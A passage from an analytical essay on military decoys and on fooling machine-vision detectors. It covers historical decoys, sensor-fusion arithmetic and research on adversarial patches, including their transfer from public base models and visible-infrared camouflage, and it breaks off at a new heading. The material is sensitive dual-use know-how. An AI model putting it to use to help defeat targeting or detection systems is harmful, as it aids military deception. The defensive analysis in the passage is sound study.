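The turtle and the false espresso show that a designed surface can keep a false label when seen from many angles, but they deceived classifiers, and a detector would also have to pick the false target out of its background. The outdoor and aerial tests produced false findings only by accident. The patches on the Jeep turned one vehicle into two detections. In the simulated city, SegFormer-B0 tended to miss much of a truck's plain, box-shaped body, and putting almost anything on the roof made it recognise more of it. A plain grey square did so in 96 per cent and an ordinary decal in 98 per cent of cases. These objects added evidence of a vehicle without any adversarial design, but the vehicle was real.

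*Structured Adversarial Camouflage* mentions physical decoys as a possible future use of its patterns. Patterns used this way would have the same limit as the Jeep's patches, because a pattern too fine for the camera to resolve can neither create a false tank nor hide a real one. Distance affects an inflatable tank less, because its outline is still visible after the smaller details have blurred together.

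## Must a decoy fool many sensors at once?

An inflatable tank can have a convincing outline but give off no engine heat, which hardly matters if the enemy has only a camera. For most of their history, decoys had to fool only the sensors the enemy used, in the conditions in which the enemy used them. Where software fuses data from several sensors, a decoy's success also depends on how the software combines that data.

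### False airfields by day and by night

In 1940 the Royal Air Force set up two kinds of decoy airfield. The day sites imitated small satellite airfields and had no buildings, while the night sites imitated airfield lighting. The table compares German attacks on the decoys up to 19 September with attacks on the real stations they protected.

| | Attacks on decoys | Attacks on real stations | Share on decoys |
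|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 13 | 27 | 33% |
| Night | 95 | 34 | 74% |

The RAF blamed the weaker daytime result on the day decoys' lack of buildings, which seemed to be what drew German crews to the real stations. At night, crews could not see whether a site had buildings. The decoys also included more night sites than day sites, at least 56 against 36, but that explains only part of the difference. The night figure probably overstates how many attacks the decoys diverted, because some crews that bombed the lamps might never have found the real station.

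When the Germans turned to bombing cities, the British added decoy fires. They planned to light these after the first wave had bombed the real target, so that later waves would aim at the wrong fires, according to Keele University's *First study of its kind sheds new light*. By the end of the war, 237 such sites protected 81 towns and cities.

German crews could also find a city by following radio beams, which a bonfire could not imitate. A separate British unit, No. 80 Wing, interfered with the beams. According to an official RAF despatch in The Gazette, the interference was so subtle that the Germans hardly noticed their navigation aids were leading them astray. The despatch credits the wing, working alongside the decoys, with diverting a great number of bombers. A deceiver facing two sensors therefore doesn't need one object that fools both if someone else can mislead or disable the second.

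### Counting tanks in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day bombing campaign in 1999, Serbian forces set out dummies for pilots to find. A source in the peacekeeping force told The Times (1999) that at 500 miles an hour and 15,000 feet "it is easy to be fooled". General John Jumper, the U.S. Air Force commander in Europe, defended that altitude by arguing that a laser-guided bomb works just as well from there. But the bomb's accuracy does not help the pilot identify the target, so a pilot who mistakes a dummy for a tank will hit the dummy just as accurately.

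How much the bombing achieved is still disputed. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) gives these competing figures for Serbian equipment hit.

| | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon estimate, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian claim | 13 | 6 | 27 |

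Newsweek took its figures from the draft report of a team that had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, reports that the team counted 58 accurate strikes, while NATO had confirmed 744. Air & Space Forces Magazine replies that the team reached the sites between four weeks and three months after the strikes, by which time the Serbs had removed everything they could repair. The team also found 12 self-propelled guns that pilots would have reported as tanks, which brings the tank total to 26. According to The Independent, NATO based the other 67 of its 93 claimed tank kills on evidence such as tracks where the Serbs had dragged tanks away. Critics wrote to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the analysts had made a case for only 77 tanks and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 repeat hits as separate kills.

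None of these figures is a count of decoys. According to The Irish Times, Newsweek reported that NATO had blown up hundreds of cars, trucks and decoys. But the gap between the claims and the wrecks also includes misses, repaired vehicles and possible double counting, so it can't show how many bombs hit decoys.

NATO accepted a pilot's report of a strike if at least one other source supported it, and 55 per cent of the confirmed strikes had only one other source. That source could be the cockpit video. A camera on the aircraft records the same dummy the pilot sees, from the same height, so its agreement with the pilot is weak evidence that the target was real.

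### Ukraine's false Patriots

Ukraine protects its American-made Patriot air defence systems with decoys built from materials including painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, American air defence officers deployed to support Ukraine, describe the decoys in an article for the Modern War Institute. They call them "medium fidelity", meaning that a reconnaissance drone at its usual height cannot tell them from real equipment.

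The decoys don't need to be better, because the Russians rarely get a good look at them. Jamming and the threat from air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap, expendable drones with low-resolution video. The Ukrainian crews also stay near the decoys, move the false radar and launchers, and tend to them after a strike. This activity serves the same purpose as the laundry and smoke on the dummy landing craft of 1944.

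In the article's opening scene, a satellite picks up electronic signals and guides a drone to the area. The drone's crew find what look like a launcher, a generator and a radar, and attack drones destroy the radar. Russian bloggers later notice an unusual generator, interceptors apparently made of wood, and a man calmly driving a tow truck to the wreck. The search used two sensors, but the decoy may have had to fool only the drone's, since the signals could have come from a real Patriot nearby. Real Patriot units in Ukraine also transmit as little as possible, so a decoy's silence does not give it away.

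Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still defending itself with Patriots. This mismatch is weaker evidence that the decoys work than Alexander and Burlison take it to be, because officials have reasons to exaggerate and may count one destroyed radar or launcher as a whole system.

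### The rule decides

Suppose an observer has three sensors that err independently, and a decoy fools each with probability 0.8. If all three must agree before the system reports a target, the decoy succeeds with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. If two are enough, the decoy also succeeds when exactly one sensor rejects it, which adds 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384 and brings the total to 0.896. If one is enough, the decoy fails only when all three reject it, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

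Now suppose a real tank's concealment defeats each sensor with the same probability. If all three sensors must agree, the concealment has to defeat only one of them to keep the tank hidden, but if one report is enough, it has to defeat all three.

| Sensors that must report a target | Decoy accepted | Real target stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 99% |
| Any two | 90% | 90% |
| Any one | 99% | 51% |

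The rules rank in the opposite order for the two tricks, so none of them protects the observer against both. An observer worried about decoys should require agreement among sensors, while one worried about a hidden missile launcher should follow up every report, even if only one sensor makes it. A deceiver who uses both tricks at once benefits whichever rule the observer chooses.

A majority vote does worse here than a single sensor, which the decoy would fool only 80 per cent of the time. Voting amplifies whatever each sensor does most often, so it helps only when each sensor is usually right. If the decoy fooled each sensor 30 per cent of the time, a majority vote would cut its success rate to 22 per cent.

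Most simple decoys deceive one sensor well and the others poorly. A canvas tank, for example, might fool a camera with probability 0.9, but a thermal camera and a radar with probability only 0.1 each. It would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time if it had to fool all three sensors, 17 per cent if it had to fool a majority, and 92 per cent if fooling one were enough. Whether it also needs heat and a radar echo therefore depends almost entirely on the rule for combining the sensors' results.

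Better software weights each sensor's evidence instead of counting votes. Suppose the odds start even, the two cameras each favour "tank" by 4 to 1, and the radar favours "not a tank" by 20 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of 16 to 20 that the object is a tank, or a probability of 44 per cent. A majority vote would accept the decoy, but weighting the evidence puts the probability just below a 50 per cent threshold. But the weights have to be right, and an observer who has rarely met decoys may not know how much a missing radar echo should count.

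### Sensors that fail together, or not at all

The most doubtful assumption in this arithmetic is that the sensors err independently. Cloud can block an ordinary camera and a thermal camera at the same time, and two models trained on the same exercise ground can learn the same misleading cue. A simple model of this gives all three sensors the same result in some fraction of cases and lets them err independently in the rest.

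| Sensors that must report a target | Always independent | Same result half the time | Always the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 66% | 80% |
| Any two | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Any one | 99% | 90% | 80% |

The figures are the chance that the observer accepts the decoy. As the sensors become more alike, the rule matters less, until three sensors give the same result as one. Shared errors help the decoy against the strict rule, which an observer would adopt to reject decoys. NATO's use of cockpit video to confirm a pilot's report is an example.

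Combat also disables sensors. If the system requires only the working sensors to agree, losing one raises the decoy's chances from 51 to 64 per cent, and losing two raises them to 80. If one sensor's report is enough to declare a target, the same losses help a hidden tank equally, because it has fewer sensors to escape. The observer could instead report nothing until all three sensors are working again, but then jamming one of them would hide every real target as well.

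### RAND's case for fusion

Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion as a defence against adversarial attacks. They point out that a printed patch on a vehicle would not fool imaging radar or a system that intercepts signals. Their radar experiment suggests that fusion has another advantage, because a measure that hides a vehicle from one sensor can prompt the observer to check with another. They digitally added the echo of a small reflector to vehicles in radar images, and the detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. But the reflector also made a bright spot that might lead the observer to send a camera or ask a person to look.

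When Zhang and colleagues scattered the reflectors at random in the same experiment, the detector's average precision stayed at 57 per cent. Frequent, confident false alarms would have lowered that figure, so the detector probably rarely mistook a bright spot alone for a vehicle.

Their warning about fusion comes from a road accident. On 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times. Each change erased her earlier positions, so the software could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions, and American accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

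Zhang and colleagues say that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, and conclude that an unusual case for one sensor may also be unusual for another, which would defeat a majority vote. The conclusion is reasonable, but the crash is an imperfect example because, by their own reading, Uber's software did not take a vote. It accepted each sensor's detections as they appeared. The crash better supports their other recommendation, to keep a continuous record of each object and match new detections to it, whatever their labels.

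That recommendation matters for deception too. A system that discards an object's history whenever its label changes could lose track of a real vehicle just because its sensors classify the vehicle differently. A deceiver could cause this without getting the sensors to produce the same false classification.

### Attacks that span several sensors

In a 2021 experiment on self-driving car perception, 3D-printed objects evaded every detector tested that combined a camera with lidar, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). Zhang and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes a composite object that interferes with a camera, lidar and radar together. Such work is still uncommon. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving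 cars' perception and found that only a few addressed sensor fusion and that real-world testing was limited.

The physical trial most relevant to military use is in *CDUPatch* (2025), by Long, Jiang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. They designed a coloured pattern that also produces a pattern of heat, because different colours absorb different amounts of sunlight. In digital tests on one detector, a version designed without this effect succeeded against 21 per cent of vehicles in infrared, and the full version against 74 per cent. The first figure supports Zhang and colleagues' view that a pattern made for one sensor does poorly against another, and the second shows that a designer can design for both.

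Long and colleagues then put boards 1.2 metres wide on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from drones. They report that the boards worked from 10 to about 100 metres, farther than in the single-camera trials. In what they label a real-world comparison, the designed board hid cars 71.5 per cent of the time in visible light and 75.6 per cent in infrared, while plain coloured boards never exceeded 11 per cent. An observer who checked both images would miss a car only if the board hid it in both. That would happen 54 per cent of the time if the two misses were independent, and up to 71.5 per cent of the time if they coincided.

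The heat pattern depends on sunshine, so it should fade after dark. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, instead relied on emissivity, or how readily a material gives off heat radiation. The radiation from a surface is

*j* = *εσT*⁴

where *ε* is the emissivity, *σ* a constant and *T* the absolute temperature. A surface with an emissivity of 0.90 gives off six times as much as one of 0.15 at the same temperature, on a cold day or a hot one. In simulated snow, desert and night scenes, the patches succeeded against 54 to 59 per cent of targets, depending on the detector.

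Huang and colleagues did not build anything, and the formula leaves out reflected heat radiation, which would matter outdoors. A surface with an emissivity of 0.15 reflects most of the heat radiation that reaches it, so a thermal camera pointed at it mostly records radiation from the surroundings. If the surroundings are as warm as the surface, the contrast disappears. Huang and colleagues argue that an object's own radiation dominates in typical driving conditions, but that is hard to accept for the shiny material.

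Making two sensors disagree can be more effective than deceiving each one separately. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked detectors that rely on an object appearing in the same place in the visible and infrared images. On one such detector, a camouflaged patch alone hid 44 per cent of vehicles. Also shifting the vehicle slightly in the infrared image raised this to 60 per cent. But Zhu and colleagues made the shift by editing the image, and a patch on a real vehicle cannot produce it. They compare the shift to the mismatch when two cameras photograph a moving object at slightly different moments, which a deceiver would have little control over.

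All of these attacks hide or disrupt a real object, whereas Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted a false car or pedestrian into recorded camera and lidar data at matching positions. The detector accepted it in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5 per cent). They built no hardware. A physical version would have to create both false signals in the right place within the same fraction of a second, while the car carrying the sensors was moving.

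The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the phantoms came from recordings of real cars and pedestrians and so were good copies, like a well-made inflatable tank. Khan and Hasan altered both kinds of data in every scene, so the 85.5 per cent figure does not show how much the matching camera image contributed.

A solid decoy avoids the timing problem because its shape and radar echo come from the same object and so match from every direction. A wrecked vehicle, for example, has the right outline and metal, and lacks mainly the heat of a running engine.

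## What must the deceiver know about the observer?

The less a false target resembles the real one, the more the deceiver generally has to know about the observer. A deceiver can use a wrecked vehicle as a decoy without knowing much about the observer. Cutting chaff requires knowing the radar's wavelength, and designing an adversarial pattern against a particular model requires knowing what that model has learned.

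### How Britain studied German radar

Radars and radio beams have to transmit to work, so an enemy can study them by listening. In June 1940, an RAF aircraft picked up Knickebein, the radio beams that guided German bombers to their targets at night, according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). German crews heard the beams on the receivers they already carried for landing in bad weather, so a crashed bomber contained no special equipment that might reveal the system.

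The British also examined German equipment where they could reach it. After the crew of the German warship Graf Spee scuttled it off Uruguay in December 1939, a British radar expert inspected the aerials of its gunnery radar on the wreck. In 1941, RAF photographs revealed several sites of the Würzburg, another radar, which directed anti-aircraft guns and searchlights. But the photographs could not show how the radar worked inside.

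On the night of 27–28 February 1942, 120 British paratroopers landed near Bruneval, on the northern French coast, took apart a Würzburg radar and carried several of its main components away by sea. Two died and six were captured. The radar scientist Don Preist waited offshore to help choose what to bring back, but enemy fire kept him from landing (Penley, 2011). Penley credits laboratory analysis of the captured parts with making it possible to jam German radars, which helped both the bombing campaign and the Normandy landings.

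A deceiver using chaff had to know the frequency of each type of German radar, because it determined how long the strips had to be. The Würzburg worked at about 560 megahertz and needed strips about 27 centimetres long, while early-warning radars worked at roughly 90 to 120 megahertz and needed strips of 1.25 to 1.7 metres. Britain's Moonshine device, which sent radar pulses back to create a false picture on German screens, also had to match the radar it was meant to mislead.

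Seized equipment was more reliable than testimony. TRE, Britain's main radar laboratory, produced the *Final Technical Report on the German RDF Equipment Captured at Bruneval*. An introduction to a modern transcript identifies errors in some of the report's details and suggests that prisoners had given false or distorted information.

How much the raid achieved is less certain. In *What did Britain really gain from the daring 1942 Bruneval raid?*, Boff argues that it did little to reduce Bomber Command's casualties. Casualties are a harsh test, because they also depended on German fighters and tactics, and bombers did not carry Carpet, the jammer engineers developed from the captured parts, until late 1943. But that delay partly supports Boff's doubts, since Britain needed well over a year to turn its knowledge of the radar into a working countermeasure.

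### How Britain knew what the Germans believed

The British relied on double agents and codebreakers to learn whether the Germans believed a false story, since they could not learn this from knowing how a radar worked. By July 1942, according to HistoryNet, the British had concluded from decoded German intelligence reports and other inside sources that they controlled every German spy in Britain. Masterman, in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claims that Britain "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in the country. He helped to run the double agents, so he had reason to praise the system, but the decoded reports were independent evidence that it worked.

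Double agents and decoded messages were much more useful together. A double agent could send the Germans a false report, and the codebreakers might later read how German intelligence had interpreted it. Without the decoded messages, the British would have known what their agents had reported but not whether anyone believed it. A German officer who realized that an agent was a double could have kept writing to him to mislead the British.

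The Allies used decoded messages to follow German plans and movements before and after the Normandy landings, according to the CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies*. They could therefore see how far the Germans believed the Fortitude story while there was still time to adjust it.

### Full access, no access and substitutes

A deceiver can learn less from a camera than from a radar, because a camera transmits nothing and the model that processes its pictures may run on a distant computer.

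An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and all the internal numbers set during training. The attacker can calculate how changing any pixel would affect the score, as in the earlier example with 10,000 pixels. An attacker with black-box access has no inside knowledge of the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a real enemy would probably have partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the training data.

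A black-box attacker can design an attack against a substitute model and hope it transfers to the real one, which may happen if both have learned the same features. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a study from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, describes another method, in which the attacker sends the model many inputs and uses its answers either to improve an attack step by step or to build a copy of the model. An army does not normally let its enemy query its detector, so a battlefield deceiver usually has to rely on transfer.

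Smith and Ingram add that breaking into the computer system is often more practical than designing an adversarial example, provided the attacker can get in. An intruder could also copy the model, which would turn a black-box problem into a white-box one.

### RAND's test of inside knowledge

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues measured how much inside knowledge helped an attacker. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, and the classifier was right 73 per cent of the time. They then attacked it with the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which slightly lightens or darkens every pixel, and varied what the attacker knew.

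| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the internal numbers | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The attacker with no inside knowledge cut accuracy by 55 points, 85 per cent of the drop achieved with full knowledge. Knowing the architecture helped about as much as knowing the training data, and the one-point difference probably means little. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the black-box attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent.

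These results suggest that secrecy gives very little protection, but CIFAR-10 is a toy dataset. It has ten classes, so guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. All five attacks left the classifier close to that level, so there was little room for differences between them. The classifier was also weak, since Ilyas and colleagues had reached 95 per cent on the same dataset three years earlier. The attacker could alter every pixel of a picture already cropped to its subject, whereas a deceiver with a painted vehicle can alter only part of the scene, and a detector also has to find the vehicle.

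The substitutes may also have been unusually good. When the attacker knew the training data but not the architecture, the substitute was a network of the same type as the target with half as many layers. An enemy might guess the architecture much less accurately. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary and recommend that the Pentagon run similar tests on the models it uses.

### Transfer between modern models

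A much larger experiment from September 2026 found that transfer was usually weak. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to recognise faked pictures of faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of initial training and five sets of fake pictures. For each classifier, they altered 2,000 fakes, too slightly for most people to notice, to make that classifier accept them as real. They then tested the altered pictures on the other 59.

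Two methods of attack each succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time against the classifier they were designed for. Against the other classifiers, a standard combination of attacks succeeded 7 per cent of the time on average, and an attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise succeeded 20 per cent of the time.

The next table shows how many percentage points more often an attack succeeded when the substitute and the real model had something in common.

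| What the two models shared | Standard attack | Attack designed to survive small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | +22 | +13 |
| Initial training | +9 | +21 |
| Set of fake pictures | +3 | +19 |

A pattern on a vehicle has to survive changes of angle and light, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide. It suggests that knowing how an army trained its model would help a deceiver more than knowing the model's exact architecture. But face pictures are very different from aerial views of vehicles, and these attacks altered the whole picture.

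Tests on object detectors have produced less consistent results. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing to fool YOLOv2, a detector from 2017, and tested it on computer-generated pedestrians seen from above. The clothing hid the pedestrians from YOLOv2 about 90 per cent of the time. Small versions of YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 missed 36 and 33 per cent of them, but YOLOv12, from 2025, missed only 8 per cent. Seven older patterns by other researchers did worse, and none made YOLOv12 miss more than 8 per cent.

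The choice of substitute mattered too. Patterns designed against one detector based on a transformer, a newer type of network, worked on YOLO models about 74 per cent of the time, while patterns designed against YOLO models worked on that detector 16 to 62 per cent of the time.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report much stronger transfer. In every pairing of eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN, their patches cut average precision to below 45 per cent of its normal value. But the text and the table are inconsistent about which axis shows the attacked model, so it is unclear which substitutes worked best. Yan and colleagues also did not compare their patches with a plain patch of the same size, and they tested the range of their printed patches only from 0.5 to 1.5 metres.

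*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) also reports patches that remained effective on YOLOv8, YOLO11 and a recent transformer-based detector. But a poor substitute detector can make a patch nearly useless. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches on detectors they had not been optimised for, and the average precision of YOLOv11 fell only from 45.7 to 41.5 per cent. It fell to 25.5 per cent when the pictures also contained noise, though noise alone might account for much of that drop.

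A deceiver therefore cannot assume that a pattern that fools one detector will fool another. But a pattern developed against a well-chosen substitute detector sometimes works very well, so the observer cannot assume it will fail.

### Do captured drones and public models replace captured radars?

During the Second World War, captured aircraft sometimes revealed secret technology to the enemy. In February 1943, a British bomber carrying H2S, a radar that mapped the ground below, crashed near Rotterdam. The German company Telefunken examined the wreckage and was told to build six copies of the radar. German engineers then developed Naxos, a receiver that let night fighters home in on H2S transmissions.

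A drone that recognises targets itself carries its model on board, just as the bomber carried H2S. Smith and Ingram describe how developers compress models to fit on small, low-power computers for this purpose. If the owner has not encrypted or erased the model, a captured drone could give the enemy white-box access to every other drone with the same software. A drone that only sends video to a distant computer would reveal its camera but not the model.

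There seems to be no public record of an army recovering a model from a captured drone and using it to design a pattern. The H2S case shows that armies exploit captured sensors, but extracting and attacking a model is a different task. Knowledge of a model could also go out of date sooner than knowledge of a radar, because a drone's owner can change its software much faster than Germany could replace the more than 4,000 Würzburgs it had built.

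The evidence about public models is better, though it comes from research rather than war. Because labelling aerial pictures is expensive, many developers start from a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own pictures. An enemy can download the same base model and use it as a substitute for the fine-tuned one.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether a fine-tuned detector inherits the weaknesses of its base model. They took a YOLOv3 detector that already recognised cars from above and fine-tuned it on 780 pictures from a camera overlooking a street. They designed two patches for a car's roof, one to fool the base model and one to fool the fine-tuned model. They repeated the test on drone footage of a car park, and tried a patch made for YOLOv3 on YOLOv11n, a much smaller detector. The table gives the average confidence with which each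 fine-tuned detector recognised cars.

| Detector | No patch | Patch made without access to it | Patch made with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, street camera | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| YOLOv3, drone over car park | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YOLOv11n | 0.66 | 0.55 | Not reported |

On the street, the patch made against the base model pushed average confidence below the usual threshold of 0.5, so fine-tuning had not removed the weakness. A printed version on real car roofs had almost the same effect. Average confidence was 0.38, but the scores varied widely. In the car park, the patch left average confidence just above the threshold, while a random patch left it at 0.93. The effect on YOLOv11n was smaller, which again suggests that the substitute has to be closely related to the real model.

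This experiment shows that a public base model can serve some of the purposes of a captured radar, but Wang and colleagues made the attacker's task easier by assuming that the attacker had the same pictures of the site as the defender. An enemy might photograph the same kind of street but would seldom have the defender's training set.

### A score in the laboratory, a strike on the battlefield

A laboratory attacker can see how close an attack came to succeeding. If a patch lowers the detector's confidence score from 0.90 to 0.82, the detector still finds the car, but the attacker knows the change helped and can build on it. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that relies on such scores. It counts as black-box, but an enemy would rarely have the scores it needs. Other methods use only the model's final outputs, but they also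 depend on querying it repeatedly.

On the battlefield, the deceiver usually sees only whether the enemy attacked. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that a new net hides his tank. If the net does not work, the enemy still attacks on only one day in five, because of bad weather, a shortage of missiles or more important targets. After *n* quiet days, the probability that the net works is

1 / (1 + 0.8ⁿ)

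This gives 56 per cent after one quiet day, 75 per cent after five and 90 per cent after ten. He might have learned more from a single look at the detector's score than from the ten days. He also can't tell from the quiet days why the net works. The detector may have missed the tank, or a person may have rejected a correct detection.

A strike on a decoy is more informative, since an enemy has little reason to waste a missile on something he knows is false. But comparing two designs still takes many trials. If one decoy draws fire on 50 per cent of the enemy's opportunities to attack it and another on 30 per cent, the deceiver needs more than 90 trials of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The enemy might change the model before those trials are finished.

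The experiment by Mamede and colleagues gives some idea of how much an attacker would gain from better feedback. They also calculated how often at least one of many attacks would fool a classifier, excluding substitutes that shared the classifier's architecture or had trained on all of the same fakes. The success rate rose to 64 per cent, compared with averages of 7 and 20 per cent for single attempts. This is an upper limit, because to reach it the attacker would have to try 60 to 80 altered versions of each picture and learn which one had worked.

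Even after that many attempts, the classifier still got about a third of the pictures right. If the attempts had been independent, a success rate of only 5 per cent each would have been enough to fool it on about 95 per cent of the pictures. The failures must therefore have tended to occur together. A deceiver who keeps trying related patterns may gain less than the same number of independent attempts would provide.

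Britain's codebreakers gave it feedback closer to the laboratory kind, because they could read the enemy's assessments directly instead of inferring them from where bombs fell. Modern deceivers sometimes get weaker feedback when the enemy publishes strike videos or claims to have destroyed equipment that is still intact, as Russian officials may have done with Ukraine's Patriots. Unlike the decoded messages, such claims are meant for the public.

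### What can the observer do about it?

Zhang and colleagues advise an army to protect its training data and the details of its models. In their test, complete secrecy saved only ten points of accuracy. Attacks transfer less well between modern models, which supports their advice more strongly than that test does, especially if the army also avoids well-known base models. Mamede and colleagues object that secrecy does not make a model robust, and they are right that a weak result from one substitute model proves little. But their strongest evidence, the 64 per cent figure, depends on the attacker learning which attempts succeeded. An observer should therefore also keep secret which decoys he has recognised. He could occasionally strike a known decoy, or claim to have destroyed it, to persuade the deceiver that a failed design works.

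Another defense is to make the model less similar to publicly available ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on pictures with random patches on the cars, and for part of the training they also blacked out everything except the cars. The detector's average confidence on the street was 0.73 against a patch made for the base model and 0.62 against one made with full knowledge of the detector. The strongest attack they tried lowered average confidence to 0.48, so a well-informed attacker could still cause many misses.

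An observer can also add something that the enemy cannot easily copy. Zhang and colleagues scrambled each picture in a secret way before the classifier processed it. This made attacks much less effective, but the model's accuracy on normal pictures fell by 20 per cent because scrambling also destroys local patterns that the model needs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences and found that attackers could get past many of them by designing patches with the defence in mind. Defences that used complex or randomised models resisted these attacks relatively well.

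An army might also keep spare models and switch to one when it learns that the enemy has stolen the model in use. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting their training data into three parts and training a separate model on each. Under a black-box attack, the three models were right 10 to 12 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data, because each had learned from fewer pictures.

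These figures allow a rough estimate of when spares are worth having. A single full model keeps 8 per cent accuracy under attack if the enemy has stolen it and 18 per cent if not, so its average accuracy is 18 − 10*p* per cent, where *p* is the probability of theft. A spare keeps about 11 per cent in either case, if the army always notices the theft and switches in time. The spares therefore help only if *p* is above about 0.7. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend them only when a white-box attack is very likely. This estimate overstates the value of the spares, because the stolen model has the same architecture and would make a good substitute for attacking them.

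Dividing the data causes the weakness, so an army could instead train every spare model on all of it and vary the architecture and the base model. The results of Mamede and colleagues suggest that an attack developed on a stolen model would then be less likely to work on the spares. But the spares would still share their training data, and in their experiment, sharing it made the more robust attack succeed 19 percentage points more often.

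## What has been tried against machine vision in war?

Researchers in a laboratory know which model they are attacking and can count its mistakes, but battlefield reports seldom include this information. Showing that a trick worked against machine vision in war requires evidence that an army used the trick, that the enemy was using machine vision, that the software made a mistake, and that the mistake changed what the enemy hit. None of the best-known cases meets all four conditions.

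### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks in black-and-white paint began to appear on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The pattern covered most of the outside, including the wheels. He could not tell whether the dark areas were black paint or the trucks' usual dark green.

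The presumed observer is the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine has flown since spring 2026. It is made of polystyrene and costs $6,000, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Ukraine uses it to attack Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Software may flag an object in the drone's video, the operator selects it, and the drone steers itself to the target.

The explanation that the paint is meant to fool software came from Russian military bloggers. One captioned a picture "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", and another named the Hornet drone, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), on the Russian site www1.ru, also names the Hornet but cites only "available information".

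Several Western experts found the explanation plausible. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training pictures would certainly affect its detector. But he did not report testing the paint on the Hornet's software, and nobody has published a measurement of the paint's effect. One of the Russian bloggers doubted that it would affect modern algorithms at all.

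The laboratory results are mixed, so "certainly" is too strong. In digital tests by Du and colleagues, even a random pattern on a car's roof clearly lowered the detector's scores. But in simulated-city tests by Shrestha and colleagues, an ordinary decal on a truck's plain roof nearly always helped one model recognise more of the truck. Stripes on a box-shaped truck could help or hinder recognition.

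The paint would matter most while a drone is searching, as Newdick suggests. An operator who relies on the software's alerts may never notice a truck that the software misses, but one who watches the video will probably notice a striped truck sooner than a green one. Once the operator has selected the truck, the software only has to follow it, and bold stripes may make that easier.

People still do much of this work. The Radionavigation Laboratory wrote in July 2026 that remote operators were still flying the battlefield drones. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. The stripes could still be useful, because software may have chosen which trucks the human saw, especially if one operator was supervising several drones.

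The drones may also carry thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told Modern Ghana that the paint would then offer very little protection, because it does not change how a vehicle looks in infrared. She is probably right that it would offer little protection, since the engine is still hot. But paint can affect how a vehicle looks in infrared, because dark paint absorbs more sunlight than white paint. Long and colleagues used this effect to give their coloured boards a heat pattern.

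Even the Russian army might struggle to find out whether the stripes work. Suppose drones hit 10 per cent of plain trucks in a month and 7 per cent of striped ones. The army would need to compare about 1,350 trucks of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If it painted the trucks on the most dangerous roads first, the striped ones might be hit more often even if the paint helped.

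### Ships that were meant to be seen

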